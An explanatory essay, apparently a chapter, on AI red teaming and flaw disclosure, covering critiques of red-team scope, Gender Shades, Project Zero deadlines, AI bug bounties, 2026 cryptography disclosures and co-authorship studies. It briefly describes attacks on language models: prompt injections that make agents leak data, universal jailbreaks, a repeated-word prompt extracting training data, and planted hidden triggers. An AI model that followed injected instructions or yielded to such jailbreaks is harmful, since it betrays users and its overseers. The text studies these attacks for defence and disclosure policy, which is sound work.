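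| DEF CON, 2023 | Capture the flag, a hidden number to steal, an agreed delay before publication | Challenges on bias, efforts to recruit a wider range of testers | Human graders, an on-call therapist |
| Microsoft, to 2025 | Threat models, attacks on whole systems | Tests by responsible AI specialists | Tests for offensive output |

Some entries fit more than one column, since fairness researchers and content moderators both worry about hate speech. The best-documented influence is that of content moderation on Anthropic, whose researchers interviewed trust and safety professionals and used the industry's moderation guidelines to draw up their list of 20 labels. Reviewers could preview and skip disturbing conversations, and they had a group chat with one another and the researchers.

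### Objections from security practitioners

A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in his field get annoyed when others describe tests of fairness or transparency as red teaming. He reported them as saying, "That's not really red-teaming." After the 2023 contest, which didn't require anyone to break into anything, CSET similarly noted that experts had compared prompting a chatbot to ordinary stress testing of software.

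*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a detailed criticism by comparing 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in cybersecurity. None of the AI papers described the preparatory stage at which a security team agrees on the scope of its work, and none reported attacks on the ordinary software around a model. None of the cybersecurity papers, in turn, reported an attack on an AI component.

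Sinha and colleagues argue that many AI red teams do not imitate any realistic attacker. For example, a researcher may celebrate a jailbreak that produces instructions anyone could find with a web search. Both Sinha and colleagues and Apruzzese and colleagues expect real attackers to take the easiest route, which may run through the program that connects the model to a database. A team that tests only the model can miss that route. Without rules of engagement, testers may not know whether the company will fix the flaws they find or threaten them for finding them.

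Majumdar and colleagues complain that companies use red teams to test systems that are already built, when the original purpose was to challenge a plan. They want a red team to start before an AI system is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Selbst and colleagues, writing about fairness, reached nearly the same position when they described the solutionism trap.

Some researchers reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own procedures, because the wrong structure could hold back a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that cybersecurity has already adapted to the internet and cloud computing. They accept that security teams have things to learn. Programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Security teams also tend to think about damage to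 the client, so Sinha and colleagues advise them to consult psychologists or sociologists when testing for harm to users.

The DEF CON results suggest a better reply, which is that many failures need no attacker. The player who asked about Qatar was trying to cause an error, but a student with a mistaken idea could have asked the same question innocently. Red teams that had to imitate a realistic criminal might never ask it. One responsible AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users". That is a reason to develop methods for testing ordinary use, perhaps under another name, rather than to stop looking for failures there.

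The complaint about narrow scope also applies more to published research than to practice at the largest companies. Microsoft tests whole systems, and CSET found that Google's red team also tries to steal models and plant hidden triggers in them. Smaller companies may not have the staff to do this. The complaint has become more pressing as AI agents spread, because an attacker who controls one can do more than produce offensive text.

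### Objections from social scientists

Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft Research, but their essay uses no internal company information and presents no new data. They compare AI red teaming with the early years of content moderation and warn that AI companies may repeat social media companies' mistakes. Some early moderators followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". The employees making such judgements were unlike many of the platforms' users, and they often underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies doing something similar when their staff draw up private lists of harms and adjust them as they go.

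Public contests are one response. In 2024 Singapore's government invited people from nine Asia-Pacific countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. They tested everyday uses in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. Such participants can recognise insults that an engineer in California would miss. But Singh and colleagues object that the public judges only finished systems and has no say in their design. Companies can also exploit people by asking them to describe their own marginalisation without pay to improve a product.

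The essay also examines the working conditions of red-teamers. Employees may be unable to refuse an assignment and may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. Contractors have less job security, and outside experts sometimes receive prestige or free use of a model instead of money. A tester might have to imagine being a sex trafficker or a racist, write the prompts that person would write, and read the answers. Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder after long exposure to disturbing material. Gillespie and colleagues think red-teamers also risk "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code.

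Gillespie and colleagues concede that little research exists on how red teaming affects the people who do it. Early evidence suggests the effects are mild. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions, and none of the roughly 2,200 people at the 2023 contest asked for the therapist. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help without asking for it. Both groups also worked with text, could choose their topics and could stop when they liked, so their experience is a poor guide to the health of someone who tests image generators for child abuse material every day.

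Machines could take over some of this work. DeepMind's automated method produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies from its chatbot, and OpenAI now uses simulated attackers that adapt during a conversation. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully automate the human judgements involved, and they fear that companies will neglect the people who still do the work. Progress since they wrote has weakened their doubt about finding attacks, but not their doubt about judging which replies are offensive. DeepMind gave that judgement to a scoring model, but its method built on conversations in which crowdworkers had provoked earlier chatbots, so people had already done some of the unpleasant work.

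### What "red-teamed" means on a label

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". His examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. The definition was broad enough to cover the work of all three traditions, but it gave companies little guidance on which flaws to look for. The government has since withdrawn the order, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members often use the term, acknowledges that the term's definition remains unclear.

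Two exercises with the same name may have little in common. IMDA, the Singaporean agency, held a second challenge in 2026 with the same title and a similar variety of languages, but participants no longer focused on stereotypes. Gray Swan (2025) reports on a contest, run with Britain's AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to perform 44 specific harmful actions as agents. They succeeded about 62,000 times (3.4% of attempts). Results on stereotypes and results on harmful actions can't substitute for each other, because a model that never repeats a stereotype might still send someone's money to a thief.

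A company that calls its product "red-teamed" therefore tells customers only that somebody tried to make it fail. The testers could have been ten employees working for an afternoon or a team of specialists with six months and full access. CSET warned in 2023 that the label does not necessarily mean a model is "both safe and secure", and that is still true. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know who did the testing, which version they tested and with what safeguards, what they counted as a failure, and what the company changed afterwards.

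## Disclosure: whom to tell about a flaw, and when

If a tester reports a flaw only to the company responsible, it may ignore her, but if she tells everyone, criminals may use the flaw before the company can fix it. Security researchers argued about this choice through the 1990s and 2000s, and most now practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix and then publishes. In 2017 two fairness researchers used a similar procedure for an audit of face-analysis software. People from both traditions have since tried to extend the procedure to language models, which are much harder to fix.

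### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers a bug in a photo-editing program. Anyone who opens a specially made picture in it hands control of their computer to the person who made the picture. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and vendors deal with such discoveries. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into six phases:

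1. The researcher discovers the bug.
2. She reports it to the vendor, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it. If the vendor doesn't respond, she can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in.
3. The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a patch, and the researcher may confirm that it works.
5. They tell the public about the bug and the patch, ideally at the same time.
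6. Users install the patch.

Until the fifth step, everyone involved keeps the details secret, which is called an embargo. The longer an embargo lasts and the more people it includes, the more likely a leak is. Many products contain components from other companies, so a bug in one component can involve many vendors who work at different speeds. CERT/CC advises publishing sooner if attackers are already using the bug, because secrecy then mainly keeps users from protecting themselves.

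### The quarrel over full disclosure

In the early 1990s, experts mostly discussed security holes on closed mailing lists. Bugtraq, an open list that started in 1993, let anyone read the details, a practice known as full disclosure. Critics predicted chaos, but Rauch (1999) pointed out in *Full Disclosure* that the internet had not collapsed six years later. Rauch, whose company ran Bugtraq, saw two problems with telling only the vendor: someone else may have found the hole first, and attacks sometimes appeared before the vendor had finished a patch. He also credited open discussion with teaching programmers to avoid buffer overruns, a common mistake in which a program writes more data than it has room for. He admitted that full disclosure gives dangerous code to some people who will misuse it.

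In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing the details of security flaws "information anarchy". According to Schneier (2001), Culp thought everyone would be safer if researchers kept those details to themselves.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, disagreed on economic grounds in *Debating Full Disclosure* (January 2007). Users suffer most of the damage from a security hole, so vendors have little reason to pay to fix it. Vendors used to ignore private reports, and some threatened to sue. If a researcher announced a hole without details, vendors called it "theoretical". They started patching routinely only when researchers embarrassed them by publishing everything. Some vendors and researchers then devised "responsible disclosure", which gives the vendor a head start. Schneier thought this was a good idea, but only as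 long as researchers could still threaten to publish.

A reader of Schneier's essay raised the difficult case of a security hole that nobody seems to be using until a researcher publishes it, when a teenager writes an attack and does real damage before the patch arrives. Another reader answered that nobody can know a hole is unused, because a criminal who uses it to rob a single bank will keep quiet, and the bank may too, to avoid a panic.

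The word "responsible" also caused trouble because it suggested that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced it with "coordinated". Microsoft accepted that researchers might release details before a patch was ready if attacks had already begun. It still opposed full disclosure but offered to work with people who practised it.

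This settled most of the quarrel, but not who sets the deadline. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors decide. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The company's Project Zero team now publishes flaws after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, with up to 14 extra days if one is nearly ready. Google Project Zero (2019), on a policy page it keeps up to date, reports that by July 2025 vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws. The team published the other 95 without a patch. It argues that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers very little, because they usually need to combine several to break into a device and the team typically describes only one.

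Deadlines are getting shorter now that AI models find holes quickly and cheaply. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the company's 90-day deadline with the aim of publishing serious holes after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out. An attacker with a similar model could find the same hole, so a long embargo protects users less than it once did. But volunteers who maintain free software may not be able to fix holes three times as fast. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

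### Gender Shades: the same procedure for bias

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three online services that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, offered these services for developers to build into their apps. Buolamwini and Gebru used them as any developer would, without seeing the code.

They needed a collection of photographs with enough people of each kind. Some widely used collections contained as few as 5.4% darker-skinned people, so software could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still get an excellent overall score. In Buolamwini and Gebru's own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 44.6% of the people were women and 46.4% had darker skin. They divided the people into four groups by sex and skin type and compared the error rates:

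error rate = wrong answers for the group ÷ all answers for the group

In May 2017 the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups was 20.8 percentage points for Microsoft, 33.7 for Face++ and 34.4 for IBM. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. These figures leave out faces that the software failed to detect.

Buolamwini and Gebru then followed a procedure much like coordinated vulnerability disclosure. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies their paper, with no company named, and told them when it would become public. On 9 February 2018, 52 days later, the New York Times reported the results and linked to a version that named the companies. Buolamwini presented the study at the FAT\* conference on 24 February. She also published IBM's results for an updated version of its service, as a security researcher might publish a vendor's reply. Researchers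 have since proposed the name "Coordinated Bias Disclosure" for this kind of procedure.

IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190, so all three came after the public naming. Researchers repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies to it.

| Company | Gap, May 2017 (points) | Gap, August 2018 (points) | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
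|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not measured | 22.5 | Not measured | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not measured | 31.4 | Not measured | 8.7% |

The three companies closed their gaps by making fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Error rates for that group fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men hardly changed. Amazon's software made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misjudged almost a third of darker-skinned women.

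"Actionable Auditing", the paper reporting the second test, concluded that the audit had worked much better on the companies it named than on the others. The table can't establish that, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have started out worse and improved just as much. Other evidence suggests that the audit made a difference, at least at IBM and Microsoft. Both companies referred to it when they announced their updates, and the group it had highlighted gained most. How much they would have improved without the audit is unknown.

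An audit's result also depends on which answers are counted. IBM repeated the audit itself and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. The outside researchers had found an error rate of 16.97%.

The repair also did not necessarily carry over to other uses of face recognition. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs. One task was to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, and wrong matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. IBM had tried to address the problem with a more varied collection of faces, but it took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to their use in face recognition.

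The audit also had political effects. Civil rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters about face recognition and the police. In June 2020, during large protests against racism, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The protests probably influenced the timing more than the audit, which was two years old by then.

The procedure came from security, but the delay serves a different purpose in a bias audit. An embargo on a software hole keeps criminals from using it until users have a patch. Criminals gain little from learning that IBM's software misjudges darker-skinned women, however, and the delay doesn't help those women. It mainly gives the company time to check the results and start on a repair. It may also protect the auditors, who risk a hostile response and sometimes legal trouble for breaking a company's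 terms of service. The public naming fits Schneier's argument better. The people the software misjudged were mostly not IBM's or Microsoft's customers, so the companies had little to lose until newspapers reported the errors. Naming competitors together added to the pressure, since each could expect the others to act.

### Paying people to find bias

Many companies offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security holes. At a 2021 bias contest at DEF CON, Twitter offered a bounty for finding harms in the algorithm that cropped pictures for users' feeds. People had already complained that the algorithm was racially biased. The video game company Rockstar Games used a bounty to look for systematic errors in software that flags players for cheating.

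Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, examined such schemes in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (2022). Its researchers interviewed people from the bounty business and supported the idea with several conditions. A bounty does little good unless the company has staff who can assess the reports and act on them. Bounty hunters often don't know whether they will get paid, and communities built around technical skill can exclude people who have experienced the harm themselves.

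They also found that companies usually have the right to keep the reports secret. Bounty platforms depend on those companies for income and tend to take their side. A company could therefore pay for a report of bias and never publish it. The Gender Shades auditors had no such arrangement with the companies they audited and could name them when they chose.

### When does a mistake count as a flaw?

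CVE is a public catalogue where security researchers record known vulnerabilities. It covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so biased software usually doesn't qualify. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a parallel system for flaws, which it defines as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Cattell was from AI Village, and Ghosh and Kaffee were from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

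Under the proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure process, the developer first publishes a model card, which must also list the problems the developer already knows about. Suppose the card for an image generator promises pictures without demographic bias, and a user finds that it draws nearly all doctors as men. The user sends the developer examples. The developer checks whether they support the complaint and whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the company's confidential data. If the report succeeds, the disclosure system keeps the examples and uses them to retest later versions, in case the flaw comes back.

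Cattell and colleagues want a panel because people expect a model to make some mistakes. One missed email is not a flaw worth reporting in a spam filter, but an easy way to get any email past it is. For some mistakes a single case is enough, as when Google's software labelled a Black person as a gorilla. A complaint can be misleading if the user sends only supporting examples, and a developer might dismiss a valid complaint with statistics that nobody else can check.

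The plan's main weakness is that the developer writes the standard. If a company promises little on its card, users have little to report, even if the model does a lot of harm. Cattell and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that the card for one base model from the French company Mistral was too sparse for their process, and they call for common standards for cards. Even with such standards, a job applicant rejected by a biased model never agreed to what its card says.

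### Why a model's flaw is hard to patch

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, so developers usually can't fix a flaw by replacing one faulty part, as they often can in ordinary software. They may have to retrain the model, change its design or limit what people can use it for. Retraining on examples of a jailbreak may stop that jailbreak but not a reworded version, and it can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

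It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. A model may give different answers to the same input, so one good answer is weak evidence of a fix. Companies also update their online models without telling users which version they are using. If a jailbreak stops working, the person who found it may not know whether the company fixed the flaw or an unrelated change has temporarily hidden it.

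The 90-day timetable can still be useful. In 2023, researchers at Google found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it would eventually output private text from its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Cattell and colleagues cite the case as a model of cooperation, but the researchers had to deal with only one company, and many flaws affect several companies.

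An input that jailbreaks one company's model often works on another's. Suppose a researcher finds one that works on five companies' models. If she tells only one company and publishes after it has retrained its model, she exposes the other four. If she tells all five, everyone has to wait for the slowest. Other businesses will have built the same models into their products, often without saying so publicly, and nobody has a full list of these businesses. Telling them all could involve so many people that the secret leaks.

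Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three remedies:

- Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report, with details of the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and how often it occurs.
- Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules.
- A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone affected and set a date for publication.

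Legal protection matters because testers may need to reverse engineer a system or collect data automatically, which many companies' terms of service forbid. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, says that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the companies affected.

The paper has 34 authors, including well-known people from both traditions. Nicholas Carlini has broken many published defences, and Rumman Chowdhury led the work on the DEF CON challenges. Others are lawyers, policy researchers and people who run bug bounties. Their 24 organisations include Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. So many people may have been able to agree partly because they were designing a procedure and did not have to decide whether a stereotype or a stolen password is worse. Staff at the proposed centre would have to decide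 that whenever they received more reports than they had time to handle.

### What OpenAI pays for

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Its main category covers AI agents. OpenAI will pay for a prompt injection that makes someone else's agent leak private information or do something harmful, if it works at least half the time. It will also pay for ways to make its agents misbehave at scale on OpenAI's website, to expose the company's confidential information, or to get around account bans and checks.

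The 50% rule makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet if an attacker placed it where 10,000 agents would read it, about 1,000 might follow it.

OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as one that merely produces rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. Critics of jailbreak research likewise complained that many successful attacks do no harm. A second reason for the exclusion follows from OpenAI's rule for unlisted flaws, which it may reward if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks have a discrete remedy, so if OpenAI paid for every one, people could keep rewording old jailbreaks and sending them in.

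The same rule disadvantages fairness researchers. A model's tendency to give one group worse advice may do more harm than a leaked secret, but it has no simple remedy, and bias is not among the listed categories. Longpre and Appel had urged companies to extend their bounties beyond security to safety and trustworthiness. OpenAI has extended its bounties to misuse and agents, but a bias audit like Gender Shades would qualify only as an exception.

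OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) made an existing biology bounty permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. To win it, a tester needs a universal jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer all of the company's biosafety questions. Testers have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

There is a good case for this secrecy. Project Zero defends publication on the grounds that attackers need a lot more work to turn a bug report into an attack, but anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot without further work. However, a tester who has promised silence can't threaten to publish, and Schneier thought private reporting worked only because of that threat. OpenAI could restore some of the pressure on itself by publishing how many universal jailbreaks it has paid for and how long each kept working,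 without describing any of them.

### Cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

Anthropic published some of its early findings on cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publication let outsiders check the work. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone could run the HAWK attack for a few hours and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check and needed expert attention.

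Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on, and told the US government. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

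The two companies issued a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they did not name the affected methods or say how they had found the weaknesses. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They defended the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that American companies are not the only ones doing such work.

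This differs from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in several ways. No vendor owns a piece of mathematics, so nobody could write a patch. Instead, a huge number of organisations have to replace their cryptography, which normally takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own replacement in the first half of 2027, but have not announced a date for publishing the details. The government they told includes the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may have reasons to keep a flaw open that a vendor would usually want fixed.

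Others tried to guess what the companies had left out. The government or the AI companies had briefed Cloudflare, and its chief executive advised people to assume that both main methods for securing web connections were affected. A source Schneier considered reliable told him that one widely used method was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are not yet practical. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) describes fears online that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

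Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the silence is itself dangerous. Organisations that don't know what is wrong may rush to replace everything, which costs more and can cause outages. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and NIST to explain the matter to the public because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information could answer.

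Much of Soghoian's argument supports naming the affected methods, which is different from publishing the attacks. An administrator who knew the names could replace the weakest parts first. But a name could also help a rival laboratory with a strong model concentrate its search on that one method, and the companies expect other laboratories to make progress. Since post-quantum replacements already exist, people can protect themselves without the name, though less efficiently. Temporary silence is therefore defensible, but much less so if it has no end date and no independent expert can tell the public whether the threat is as distant as the companies say.

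The next finding may be even harder for outsiders to learn about. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography, according to Soghoian. The agency had also proposed rules for future work, including security clearances for the researchers and a "first look" at their findings for the NSA.

### Which findings suit openness, and which secrecy

Publication puts pressure on companies, lets outsiders check a claim and helps people protect themselves. It also teaches other researchers, as Bugtraq did with buffer overruns. Secrecy is most valuable when the details would give an attacker a working method, the possible damage is severe and a fix will take a long time. It becomes less valuable as more people are likely to find the same flaw on their own. Applied to the cases above, these considerations point to different arrangements:

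| Finding | What an attacker gains from the details | How long a fix takes | Suitable disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that fails more often for one group | Usually little | Months | Short notice to the company, then everything, with names |
| A hole in ordinary software | Part of an attack | Usually weeks | The vendor first, with a firm deadline |
| A prompt injection against an agent | A working attack | Uncertain, perhaps never complete | The vendor first, with an early public warning about risky uses |
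| A universal jailbreak for biological weapons | A working attack with severe consequences | Uncertain | All affected developers, with public figures but not the text |
| A weakness in widely used cryptography | Possibly a great deal | Years | Government and independent experts first, then the name, and the method last |

Some findings about fairness belong further down the table. Suppose an auditor discovers that a social media company's filter catches most insults in English but misses certain insults in Amharic. Amharic speakers have an interest in knowing that the company protects them less well, but a list of the missed words would help anyone who wanted to harass them. The auditor could publish the error rates for both languages immediately, give the list only to the company, and set a date after which she will publish the list too.

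## What publication records show

The proposal for coordinated flaw reporting brought together people from the security and fairness traditions. Publication records can show how common such partnerships are, and whether the two groups write about the same problems. In large-scale studies of these records, Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what the papers are about. However, both studies compared "AI safety" with "AI ethics". Their ethics group is close to the fairness tradition, but their safety group mixes the alignment tradition with much of the research on attacks.

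### Sorting the papers

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, and five cover language technology. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML.

The researchers drew up 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", "predictive policing" and "labor rights". They kept a paper if it contained at least one term and a language model then judged that safety or ethics was its main topic. In a trial, matching terms alone produced too many unrelated papers, with false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. After both steps, 6,442 papers remained. The number per year rose from 510 in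 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

Roytburg and Miller then gave each paper a score:

safety score = safety terms ÷ (safety terms + ethics terms)

A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. A paper counts as pure safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0 and mixed if it scores anything in between. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between pure safety and pure ethics. An author's score covers all their papers, so the 51% of authors who count as mixed probably include many who write about safety in one paper and ethics in another.

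The word lists make this result somewhat less clear. The safety terms include "testing" and "validation", so a study of biased hiring software may look partly like safety research because it describes a test.

### Who writes with whom

To map collaboration, Roytburg and Miller took the 4,564 authors with two or more papers and linked any two who had co-written a paper. They measured homophily, the share of links that join people from the same camp. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

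An overall figure higher than both of its parts looks like a mistake, but it isn't. A link between the camps counts once in the overall total, but it lowers the figure for each camp. The reported percentages imply that for every 100 links between the camps, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

safety: 277 ÷ (277 + 100) = 73.5%

ethics: 214 ÷ (214 + 100) = 68.2%

overall: (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

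This sum has no separate category for mixed authors, although they make up half the network. It cannot cover only pure authors either, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics, which is impossible. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have put at least some mixed authors into one camp or the other, which makes the division look sharper than it is.

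They also compared the real network with versions in which they shuffled the authors' labels at random, and the real homophily was significantly higher. But this baseline is too low, because shuffling removes the similarity that co-authorship itself creates. Suppose two people write a paper on jailbreaks together and one other paper each. The joint paper makes up half of each person's record, so their labels will tend to match even if neither cares which camp the other belongs to. Some of the separation is probably real, but 83.1% overstates it by an unknown amount.

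Roytburg and Miller also examined how much the connection between the camps depends on a few people. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ana is two steps from Carla, through Ben. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that a few go-betweens hold the field together, because busy people lie on many paths in any network, whatever they study. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Only about five percentage points of the concentration are therefore specific to safety and ethics.

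They also tried a baseline in which each author kept the same number of co-authors but got different ones at random. There the top 1% lay on 38.3% of the paths, compared with 58.0% in the real network. This large difference shows that the real network relies heavily on its busiest members, but it also relies on them for connections within the camps.

Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the camps fragile, but in their removal tests the real network was no more fragile than the random networks used for comparison. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero in the real network and in both kinds of random network, one with shuffled labels and the other with random co-authors. After they removed 200, the share through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from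 77.0% to 18.3% with random co-authors.

The last measure is how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors can connect:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The gap is significant, but pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be that close. Part of the distance between the camps may therefore come from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups. At seven steps, the difference between same-camp and cross-camp pairs was no longer statistically significant.

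These results point to a moderate separation between the two communities, which is clearest among close collaborators. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture other kinds of influence. For example, a fairness researcher can learn to write a threat model from papers by people she has never met. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and company reports, where alignment researchers publish much of their work.

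### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics group consists of 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES, covering 2018 to July 2025. They had to assemble the safety group themselves because no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety. They started with 383 papers from their own earlier review and added 1,397 by individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research.

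They first compared the words in the titles and abstracts. Some words and phrases were typical of one group and rare in the other:

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition, lack of recourse (no way to challenge a decision) | Catastrophic risks, technical bugs, backdoors (hidden triggers that someone plants in a model) |
| Remedies | Participatory methods, intersectional fairness, institutional transparency | Circuit analysis (tracing how a network computes its answer), machine unlearning, monitoring a model's written reasoning |

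"Adversarial" and "robustness" were also much more typical of safety papers.

One of the two researchers then sorted all the papers by topic. The annotator read each title and abstract and chose up to three risks from a list of 60 for ethics papers or 56 for safety papers. In another round, the annotator could choose from both lists for any paper, which revealed where the groups overlap. Both write about seven kinds of risk:

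- models that nobody can interpret
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- poorly documented data
- differences between training data and real use
- malicious use

Ethics researchers and safety researchers often study the same topic for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations that help them prevent the failure. When a company releases a model's weights, ethics researchers ask who is responsible for the model and safety researchers ask who might misuse it. Each group also uses some methods that the other rarely or never uses. Safety researchers almost never include the people a system affects in their studies, and they do little work on reducing bias. Ethics researchers don't monitor a model's written reasoning.

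Malicious use is the area of overlap closest to the security tradition. Ethics papers cover it only briefly, but coverage has grown since 2024, with work on jailbreaks, poisoned training data and deepfakes that impersonate people. Fairness conferences have therefore started to publish work on the security tradition's topics. The researchers may have learned from security researchers or simply reacted to the same chatbots.

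Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether ethics and safety papers are growing more alike. They used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The average similarity between the two groups rose over the years. Safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, rather than the other way round.

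This could mean that the fairness tradition is influencing safety research. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which may make all scientific prose more alike. It is less clear why these tools would change safety papers in particular. A change in what safety researchers study might explain that better. They once wrote mostly about classifiers and simulated agents, and many now write about chatbots that talk to the public, so they need more of the words that ethics researchers already used.

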